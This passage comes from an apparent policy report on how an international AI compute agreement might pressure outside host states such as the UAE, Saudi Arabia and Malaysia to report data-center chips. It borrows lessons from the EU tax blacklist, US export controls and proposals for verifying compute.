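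In most countries Casano could interview only one person, often because a single official handled the EU list. Casano presents the interviews as evidence of perceptions rather than objective facts, and an official who has had to rush an unpopular law through parliament is likely to remember the pressure more vividly than the benefits. The 19 cases include rich and poor places from several continents, some blacklisted, some monitored and some on neither list. That variety helps show the range of responses, but not how common each one is.

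Several states have left the list and later returned to it, which supports the point about instability. Panama and the United Arab Emirates came off the first list by making promises, but later returned to the list. The Turks and Caicos Islands also returned after its first removal. Seychelles went on in February 2020, came off in October 2021, went back on in October 2023 and came off again in February 2024.

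## Observation: where AI compute stands and who can press its hosts

The jurisdictions on the EU tax list account for only about 1% of the profits that multinationals report abroad. The share of compute outside an agreement would depend on which states join. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. If the United States and China both joined, outside host states would have less than 18%, because countries such as Japan and Germany would probably join too. If either stayed out, members would have to list a great power, and the EU has been unwilling to list even Türkiye.

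Even a small share of the world's AI compute could matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Eighteen percent of that is about 3 million, enough for a hundred clusters the size of the 30,000-chip one in the earlier example.

### Location, owner and user

Epoch AI can base its location figures on customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same article puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. An agreement that counted chips instead of operations would therefore almost double China's measured share.

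Data on individual sites are much thinner. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was tracking just over 60 very large AI data centers in July 2026, some still under construction. Together they came to 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. This implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice Stanford HAI's earlier figure. Growth explains part of the gap, since Stanford HAI finds that capacity has multiplied by 3.3 a year. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on known clusters in China as a lower bound.

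*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers, because the sites are hard to find. Few companies make the chips, but developers can split one training run across several modest data centers.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that they often build abroad. Smaller American companies own some of the rest. Epoch AI assigns owners informally, and some large data centers belong to joint ventures, so an agreement that counted compute by owner would need a stricter definition of ownership, like the common-control test in the Dutch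 withholding tax.

The companies that train the leading models often rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of this compute. A count of chips by owner would attribute almost none of it to either company.

Throughout the AI industry, the country where an activity takes place can differ from the country whose companies own it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries occupy them. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither ownership nor location proves that a government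 controls the activity.

Chip supply is the most concentrated part of the AI compute supply chain. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* credits Google with about a quarter of all compute, three-quarters of it on chips it designed. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading chip. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all American, so a host state that falls out with Washington can't simply switch from Nvidia to Google.

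### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

Three states are plausible outside hosts. Each has large data centers or firm plans for them, and none has a leading AI developer of its own that would give it a stake in writing the rules. The table draws mostly on 2025 announcements.

| Host state | Capacity | Owners | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | G42, an Abu Dhabi company with state backing, and Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud customers, local users |
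| Saudi Arabia | 1.9 gigawatts planned by 2030 | Humain, which belongs to the state investment fund | xAI and Amazon under announced deals, local users |
| Malaysia | Several hundred megawatts running in the state of Johor by 2025, only some of it for AI | Many Malaysian and foreign data center companies | ByteDance and other Chinese companies, American cloud companies |

OpenAI ran its 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, which gives a rough conversion rate of 900,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and the full campus about 4.6 million. Saudi Arabia's target for 2030 would match what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

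The Gulf plans may be delayed. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that adversaries may increasingly see data centers as a way to harm rivals. Malaysia's growth is less speculative. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described Malaysia in 2025 as on track to become the third-largest data center country by 2026.

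In the Gulf, companies close to the state own much of the hardware, so governments could get the figures simply by asking. Malaysia would have to collect them from many private operators, including some whose owners are hard to identify. Press reports call Megaspeed International the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. It imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. If a rule counted these chips by owner, regulators would first have to establish who owns Megaspeed.

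### Who reports what today

No treaty obliges any of the three governments to tell other governments how much AI compute is on its territory. Domestic law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting in places without a leading developer. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

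Since 2024, data center operators in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to send figures on energy and water use to a European database every year. This shows that governments can make operators report annually, but the database doesn't record who rents AI chips.

Most of the information needed for compute reporting already exists. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies renting out compute have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their machines. These would probably be enough to work out how much compute a job used and whether it was a large training run, but they wouldn't show what data the customer used. The Biden administration had begun to require American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their training of very capable models. President Trump revoked the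 underlying executive order in January 2025.

The reports that now matter most are those companies must file with the US government as a condition of getting chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the agency considers likely places for chips to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Amazon can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a license, and the reports go to the US government rather than the Malaysian government.

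According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores an older license requirement for several groups of countries. Compute policy specialist Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the United States had extended its controls to these groups, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, in 2023. Each new shipment to the Gulf therefore gives Washington another chance to attach conditions.

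### An attribution rule already in force

Until November 2026, American export controls mainly covered physical chips rather than remote access to them. A Chinese company that could not import advanced Nvidia chips could rent them in Johor, which Epoch AI described in April as generally legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule's stated aim is to stop customers from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries.

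Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the rule attributes compute by user, based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The rule applies worldwide without any host state having agreed to it.

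The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of chip capacity. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed in the earlier example, that many chips would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule adds up data centers that operate as one, so an operator can't split a customer's chips among several sites to stay under the threshold. It also requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The Global Forum didn't add a comparable requirement for bank accounts until its second round of reviews.

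Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens host governments. It will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system.

The United States has a gap too, since Chinese companies may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes. Malaysia could object, as small tax havens did in 2001, that a large state demands more from others than from itself.

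### What chip access has bought

The Rhodium Group describes an early attempt to trade chips for cooperation. A January 2025 rule would have capped most countries, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, at about 50,000 H100s each over three years. A country that aligned itself with American chip controls could have received up to twice as many. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, so nobody knows how many governments would have changed their laws to get a higher cap.

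Separate deals with the Gulf states took its place. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced the Abu Dhabi campus, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Emirates promised to finance American data centers at least as large as its own and to align its security rules with those of the United States.

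Deliveries to local companies started more slowly than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Even if that limit applies to each company separately, G42's allowance is about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary deal. American companies had received licenses for their own data centers in the UAE earlier that autumn.

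The Gulf approvals are the closest existing case of a host's companies reporting on compute in return for chips. They show that two state-backed companies would accept such a duty, but not whether the reports are accurate, because export licenses are confidential. The reports go to one government, which has commercial reasons to keep chip sales going, and other members of a compute agreement would have no right to see them.

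In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports American AI chips or moves them through the country. The rule applies only to chips that leave Malaysia, so it does not cover who uses the chips that stay.

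Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Most of that period came before the permit rule, so the gap is poor evidence on whether the rule works. Nanos and colleagues find that the average price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply in 2026, to between $350,000 and $450,000, which only AI servers cost. They acknowledge that two countries' trade records seldom match. Still, a sharp price rise after the permit rule began suggests that Malaysia passed the measure it had promised without stopping the trade.

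Washington's response in November 2026 had effects within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not ship existing orders, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. By comparison, German companies lost their deductions on payments to Panama about three years after Germany first blacklisted it. Withholding chips is evidently faster than a tax penalty, but it is too early to tell whether any of the four governments will change its rules in response.

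### A 100,000-chip cluster

Suppose a company from member A owns a cluster of 100,000 chips in an outside host state. The company rents 60% of them to a customer from member B and 40% to local customers. The table shows where the chips would count under each attribution rule.

| Count by | Member A | Member B | Outside host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
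| User | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

Counting by owner is the only rule that covers the whole cluster, but it attributes work to A that A's own developers don't do. Counting by user attributes to B what its company uses and leaves 40,000 chips uncounted. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips could pass the reporting threshold in about 72 days.

Members can learn much about this cluster without the host's help. A can order its company to report how many chips it has there, who rents them and how much compute each customer uses. B can order its own company to report the 60,000 chips it rents, and the two reports should agree on those chips. Only A's company can report on the local customers, so members can't check that information against a second report. The host could also make it a crime to disclose local customers, which would force A's company to break either the host's law or A's.

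The picture changes if the owner or the larger customer comes from a state outside the agreement.

| Owner from | Larger customer from | Chips that members can get reports on without the host |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | Member B | 100,000, with a second report on 60,000 |
| Member A | Outside state | 100,000, with no second report |
| Outside state | Member B | 60,000 |
| Outside state | Outside state | None |

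In the last case, members might have the manufacturer's delivery records, but only the host could tell them who was using the chips. Physical inspection would also require the host's cooperation because, as Scher and Thiergart explain, inspectors need access to the building to count chips and install cameras.

If the United States is a member, most of the planned Gulf capacity for American companies belongs in the upper rows, because Microsoft or OpenAI could report it. G42's and Humain's own chips are harder to cover, as are data centers in Malaysia with Chinese tenants, so pressure on host governments should concentrate on these cases. Pressing the Emirates over a Microsoft data center would use up goodwill to get figures that Washington can demand from Microsoft.

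The choice of attribution rule also affects how much pressure members need to put on hosts. If an agreement's limits counted chips by host, joining would use up 100,000 chips of the host's allowance, mostly for foreigners' work, compared with only 40,000 if they counted chips by user. Hosts that depend on renting to foreigners would therefore have much less reason to stay out if chips were counted by user.

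### Adding chips to the decision test

In the earlier test, a government complied if the expected loss from penalties (*D*) and reputation (*S*) exceeded its gain from staying outside (*B*). Members of a compute agreement could also withhold chips. If *C* is the yearly value of those chips to the host, and *p* is now the chance that members list it and carry out the whole threat, the host should comply when

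*p*(*D* + *S* + *C*) > *B*.

The values below are illustrative, in millions of euros a year, with *B* = 400, *D* + *S* = 100 and *p* = 0.6.

| Situation | *C* | Expected loss | Does the host comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members withhold no chips | 0 | 60 | No |
| Members withhold chips and nobody replaces them | 800 | 540 | Yes |
| Another supplier replaces 70% | 240 | 204 | No |

Tax-style penalties and public shaming are far too small to outweigh what the host gains by not complying. The threat of losing chips can outweigh that gain, but only while the chips are hard to replace. The host stops complying once another supplier can replace more than about 29% of the chips' value. If the threat were certain to be carried out, that threshold would rise to about 63%, so a predictable policy would do much to offset the effect of a rival supplier.

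Huawei is the obvious alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. If world capacity starts 2026 at Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million H100-equivalents and keeps growing at the recent rate, and Nvidia supplies 60% of the increase, then 4% of Nvidia's output is a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents. The 500,000 chips a year that the Emirates hopes to get would exceed that, since each does more than twice the work of an H100. But China could supply a single small host with 70,000 H100-equivalents using less than a tenth of Huawei's output, if it valued the relationship enough.

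Smuggling is a second way to get around a chip ban. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. A small host might meet much of its need the same way, but it would pay more for the chips and could not easily attract reputable customers to a data center that relied on them.

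The threat also has to be believable, and American policy has changed often enough that a host can hope to wait the threat out. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that the United States began allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, and estimates that up to a million chips could go there. Ten months later, the United States was restricting remote access from Malaysia. The Malaysian government might reasonably put *p* well below 0.6. At 0.4, even the full 800 million in withheld chips would mean an expected loss of only 360 million.

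Only a few states can make the threat. If the United States stayed outside the agreement, the remaining members could hardly withhold Nvidia's chips unless Taiwan joined and was willing to stop TSMC's deliveries over American objections. If they couldn't withhold chips, they would be left with the 60 million in the table's first row.

The host's gain is uncertain too. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, models trade in compute among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12% to 20%, because everyone pays world prices for hardware. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Most foreign customers would therefore have little reason to stay in a host state whose reputation had suffered, and a host that reported reliably might even attract business. This implies a low *B* for a state that wants ordinary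 cloud customers, but it applies much less to the Emirates, which wants AI capacity partly for national power, or to a host whose customers come because nobody reports them. For such a host, *B* would also rise as its competitors joined the agreement. If it doubled to 800 million, an expected loss of 540 million would no longer outweigh it.

World capacity is multiplying by 3.3 a year, so if the members withheld new chips from a host, its share of the total would fall by about 70% within a year. That gives the host a strong reason to settle quickly. But a state that already has 40,000 chips could keep running them, unreported, for years.

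## Proposals for reviewing and listing host states

Of the penalties considered so far, only withholding chips seems large enough to make a rich host state report its compute. Researchers have suggested several ways to make access to chips or markets depend on how well a government supervises its data centers. Three of the main proposals come close to the EU's blacklist, though none copies it, and two of those three borrow directly from finance.

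### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. A jurisdiction would pass if it had adopted agreed rules for advanced civilian AI and could enforce them. The proposal is modeled on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, and on the FATF, which assesses both whether a country has laws against money laundering and whether its controls achieve 11 defined outcomes.

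In one proposed version, a certified government would license data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought, protect AI models from theft and report customers who were training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Operators could not rent chips to unlicensed developers.

Members would refuse to import products made using AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export chips to that jurisdiction. Aviation already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to the international standard, and it can bar all airlines from a country whose government does not. A well-run airline can therefore lose access because its regulator is weak, just as a careful data center company would suffer if its government refused to report.

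Trager and colleagues also propose a remedy for the uneven penalties that weaken the EU list. To be certified, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing an outsider, rather than to punish one. Such an agreement would be harder to launch. If a major market left, the other members might be unwilling to cut it off, and enforcement could become voluntary again or collapse.

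Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties in support of trade penalties. The study found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but those with trade or finance provisions did better. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

The import ban looks like the weaker half of the plan. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified state to design a car part. As more companies use AI routinely, almost any product could fall under the ban, and few importers could prove that theirs did not. A ban on chip exports is simpler because it applies to a physical product with few makers.

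### Withholding chips and checking customers

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which an international agency would check each state's regulation of frontier AI. A state that failed would face one penalty, a ban on importing the most advanced chips until it complied.

The plan has four stages: a chip registry, a record of who is responsible for each chip with random audits, security features inside the chips, and finally withholding chips from outsiders. Members would know where most chips were before they penalized anyone. Belfield notes that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part, since they control the supply chain. Five governments are easier to coordinate than the 27 that apply the EU list, but each could do far more damage by leaving.

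Belfield expects chips to be hard to stockpile because newer generations soon overtake them. This helps members who want to keep a host away from the frontier of AI, but is less useful for learning about every run above a fixed threshold, because old chips can still reach it.

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government extend this duty to companies that rent out large amounts of compute. These companies would verify customers above a threshold, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. They already bill in chip-hours, which they can convert into operations. At the speed in the earlier example, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations would be billed as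 about 69 million chip-hours. A customer could split the run among several providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

Egan and Heim also point out that a provider can cut off a rental at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. But a US law of this kind would not bind a Malaysian company that owns its chips and rents them to Chinese customers. Egan and Heim therefore call for other countries to adopt similar rules. A review could check whether host states had done so, much as the Global Forum checks that banks know who is behind each account.

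### What the verification papers say about outsiders

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reports on how much compute is in use. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only one restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing. The proposals give much more detail on how members could check one another than on states that never join.

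The proposal that restricts cloud access is also the harshest toward outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed used in the earlier example, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold.

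States outside the coalition could not get the chips. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. These measures are closer to arms control than to the EU list, under which a government receives a letter, a deadline and often an extension. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, but expect nearly all other states to follow if the two powers lead.

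*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes a milder version modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states agree on lists of sensitive goods and each licenses its own exports. Licenses for AI chips would depend on the chip type, buyer, purpose and quantity. As with the EU list, each government would enforce the common list in its own way, which would weaken the system.

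Technology might eventually reduce the need for the host's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips sold outside an agreement could carry built-in mechanisms for verifying how their owners use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, and for what, but provide no means of doing so. Until such hardware works, members will mostly depend on records that the host government can demand.

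### A sketch of a compute review

The table below is an original sketch, not a published proposal. It adapts the Global Forum's ten elements for tax information and adds one for attribution. The threshold of 1,000 chips comes from Trager and colleagues.

| Element | What the host state must ensure | Evidence a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and chips | Operators register each data center with more than 1,000 AI chips, and the number and type of chips | The register, manufacturers' delivery records and visits to a sample of sites |
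| Owners | Operators name whoever ultimately controls the site and the chips | Ownership documents for a sample, followed through every shell company |
| Large customers | Operators verify who rents large amounts of compute, the customer's parent company and the amount used | Contracts, bills in chip-hours and the customers' reports to their own governments |
| Access to records | An authority can demand the records despite secrecy clauses | The law, and a case in which the authority used it against an unwilling operator |
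| Checking | The authority inspects operators and penalizes false reports | Inspection files, corrected reports and fines |
| Legal basis for exchange | The authority may send the information to the agreement's members | A treaty in force and a complete set of reports |
| Speed | Reports and answers arrive on time | A log of requests, with comments from the members that made them |
| Confidentiality | Only authorized officials see customer data | Access logs, a security test and records of any leaks |
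| Attribution | The authority counts compute toward the state that the agreement specifies | A recalculated sample, compared with other members' totals |

Reviewers would have to decide how large a gap in the records matters. Suppose manufacturers delivered 50,000 chips to a host state, its register lists 47,000, and operators can prove that they scrapped or re-exported 2,000. The missing 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold. Reviewers could reasonably treat a gap as material if the missing chips could pass the threshold within a year, which takes about 8,000 chips. If the agreement used the 10^24 threshold of Scher and colleagues, a gap of 80 chips would be material, and hardly any host could keep records that accurate.

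The Global Forum expects a reply or a progress report within 90 days. That is too slow for compute, because the 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example passes the reporting threshold in 96 days. The host could instead require operators to send an alert when a customer's running total reaches a tenth of the threshold. In the example, the alert would come after about ten days, leaving members about 86 days to ask questions.

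Reviewers could check attribution using the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips, of which a customer from member B rents 60,000. If the agreement counts by customer, the host should attribute 60,000 chips to B and 40,000 to itself, and B's own report should also show 60,000. If B reports only 45,000, one government is wrong, and the bills should show which. Attribution should probably have its own rating, because a host that reports accurately but rejects the attribution rule is much less of a problem than one that reports nothing.

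The Global Forum can rate a jurisdiction Largely Compliant even if few partners have sent it a request. A compute review should give no passing rating until the host's first reports arrive. Small states might struggle to employ enough specialists. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that the international organization could monitor companies for any government that asked, while that government would remain responsible for imposing penalties.

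### Agreeing on a standard

The Global Forum began its reviews with an existing standard for exchanging tax information. Compute has no equivalent standard, and the proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of up to 1,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10^25, and two other proposals would ban those above 10^27.

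The lack of a common standard is an obstacle today, but probably the easiest one to remove, because states could agree on what to report before they agree on what to limit. If hosts reported chips, customers and chip-hours in a common format, members could apply whatever threshold they later chose. Governments did something similar with tax, exchanging information for years before many of them agreed on a global minimum tax. The November 2026 US rule on remote access already measures chip capacity and counts customers by the headquarters of their ultimate parent, so negotiators would not have to invent every definition.

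### Judging a state that refuses inspectors

If a jurisdiction refuses to cooperate, the Global Forum can write its report from the best information available. A compute reviewer could establish some facts in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Aircraft capture more detail but need access to the host's airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires its power companies' cooperation.

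The satellite result is based on one open-source classifier, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes no one is hiding sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. In the data they use, researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but had identified the data centers holding only 15%. That search covered only large sites, so a systematic effort should find more.

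At the earlier example's speed, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 289 days to pass 10^26 operations, so an agreement with a threshold that high would leave time for detection from outside to be useful. With a threshold of 10^24, the same cluster would need less than three days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the threshold fell at the same rate, the 289 days would shrink to 32 after two years.

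Members could list a host state for failing to report if they could show that it had a large data center and had sent no report. They would not need to know what its chips were doing. The EU listed American Samoa and Guam because they had no automatic exchange, which it could establish without finding any hidden accounts. False reports are harder to detect. A host that reports 40,000 chips but lies about who rents them could keep its passing rating for years unless a customer's government, a manufacturer or a whistleblower contradicted it.

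### Listing a strong state

The tax record is least encouraging here. The EU has kept Türkiye on its monitoring list for years, has never listed the United States, and took less than a month to drop a money-laundering list that named Saudi Arabia. Two of the three most likely outside hosts are Gulf states with money to invest, and American companies want to build there. Members would therefore have commercial reasons to accept those states' reports as good enough.

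Automatic rules might help. Under the enforcement condition proposed by Trager and colleagues, a member that kept selling chips to an uncertified host would risk its own certification. Members could also agree that a failing review leads to listing unless a large majority votes against it, so that a host's allies would have to defend it openly. But the rule would depend on reviewers resisting pressure, because pressure that no longer worked on ministers would shift to the officials who discuss the rating. Even the EU's automatic rule for Non-Compliant ratings had not put Gabon on the list by October.

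Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China seats on an executive council and a veto over the technical staff's decisions. This may be the only arrangement the two powers would accept, and it would make penalties against a small state very credible. It would also let either power protect a partner, so the Emirates might need the support of only one of them to avoid penalties.

### Penalties that are large enough and fast enough

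In the earlier decision test, a host that gained 400 million euros a year from staying outside faced an expected loss of only 204 million once another supplier replaced 70% of the withheld chips. If members added the import ban, and the chance that they carried out the threat stayed at 0.6, the ban would have to cost the host another 327 million a year to change its decision. An economy that exports as much as Malaysia could easily lose that much, but members would also lose suppliers and might face retaliation, which would make them less likely to act.

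None of this affects chips that a host already has. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let suppliers stop providing software updates to violators. Belfield describes a stronger measure: chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing their permission to run. Manufacturers would have to build this in before export, so it would not work on older chips. Scher and colleagues add that owners can refuse to install updates. A host might also prefer a weaker Chinese chip to one that a foreign government could switch off. Ongoing control over chips is still worth developing, because without it the threat becomes much weaker once a host has bought the chips it needs.

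Listing would also be too slow to stop a training run already under way. The EU took three months to list Vietnam after its poor rating. If hosts had to report each month's compute within 15 days and had another 30 days to answer a warning, a 30,000-chip cluster that started on the first day of a month would have been running for about 75 days when members stopped new chip deliveries. It would still pass the threshold three weeks later. Listing could, however, discourage the next developer from renting there.

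Members can act before an international body reaches a finding. Trager and colleagues give the example of Britain, which in 2015 stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh airport on its own authority after a charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert. A compute agreement could let members suspend chip deliveries and cloud contracts as soon as a report was late, and leave the formal listing for later. A wrongly suspended host would need a quick appeal, because it could lose customers after even a short interruption.

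### Military and commercial secrets

Governments will not let foreign officials inspect the computers that run their intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart warn that a duty to declare every medium or large data center would include classified government sites. They prefer to track AI chips, partly because most sites would then have nothing relevant to declare, as AI uses less than a fifth of data center power. Tracking chips would reduce the problem but not solve it, since some classified sites have AI chips.

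Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI, so a host could avoid questions about who was using a cluster by calling it military. One answer is to let the host withhold the purpose and users of its military chips but not their number, and to count all of them toward its own total. The host then could not hide a foreign customer's compute without using up some of its own allowance. For this to work, delivery records would have to show how many chips the country had received. The agreement would also need limits that the host cared about, because if it only required reporting, the host would lose nothing by calling a cluster military.

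Reporting could also expose company secrets, since a competitor might infer from a sudden increase in chip-hours that a developer was training a new model. Trager and colleagues note that some states are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. They propose that national regulators inspect companies and that the international body judge only whether those regulators do their work. That protects a developer at home, but a developer that rents abroad would still have to trust the host's regulator. Reports could give that regulator only the customer's identity and total usage, which the provider needs for billing anyway. Belfield describes a further safeguard in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips and learns only whether they are busy.

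### Trade law and states that did not write the rules

A host whose cloud companies lost customers could complain to the WTO, as Panama did about Argentina. Members could defend their penalties more easily if they penalized every state that failed to report and no state that reported properly. An exemption for an ally would be hard to defend. Aviation offers some support for such penalties, because the United States and China both make foreign airlines' access depend on whether the airlines' governments meet international safety standards. The comparison is imperfect because a badly maintained aircraft endangers the country it flies to, whereas an hour of computing from an unreported data center may be as safe for the customer as any other. Members would have to argue that the danger comes from what the unreported chips could be used to do, and would probably also invoke national security.

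The OECD's campaign failed in 2001 over the complaint that powerful states had written rules for others and exempted themselves. A compute agreement could face the same complaint. Belfield compares it to the criticism that the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfairly divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not, and suggests that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access to chips. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict chip sales around the world. An agreement would at least set out what a government had to do to have those controls relaxed.

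That reply has become stronger since the United States tightened its controls in November 2026. Malaysia's access to chips now depends largely on decisions in Washington, and a published standard with independent reviewers would give it something to appeal to. But the argument works only if the United States agrees to be bound by the reviewers' findings, because Malaysia would gain very little from passing its review if it still needed an American license.

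Members could make the system fairer by reviewing themselves first, under the same standard, and publishing the results. The Global Forum has criticized its own members France and Ireland, whereas the EU list does not cover EU members. Host states could also help run the body. The board of the atomic energy agency reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and a compute body could reserve some for the states that host the most chips. Practical help would matter to poorer hosts. After aviation auditors found problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

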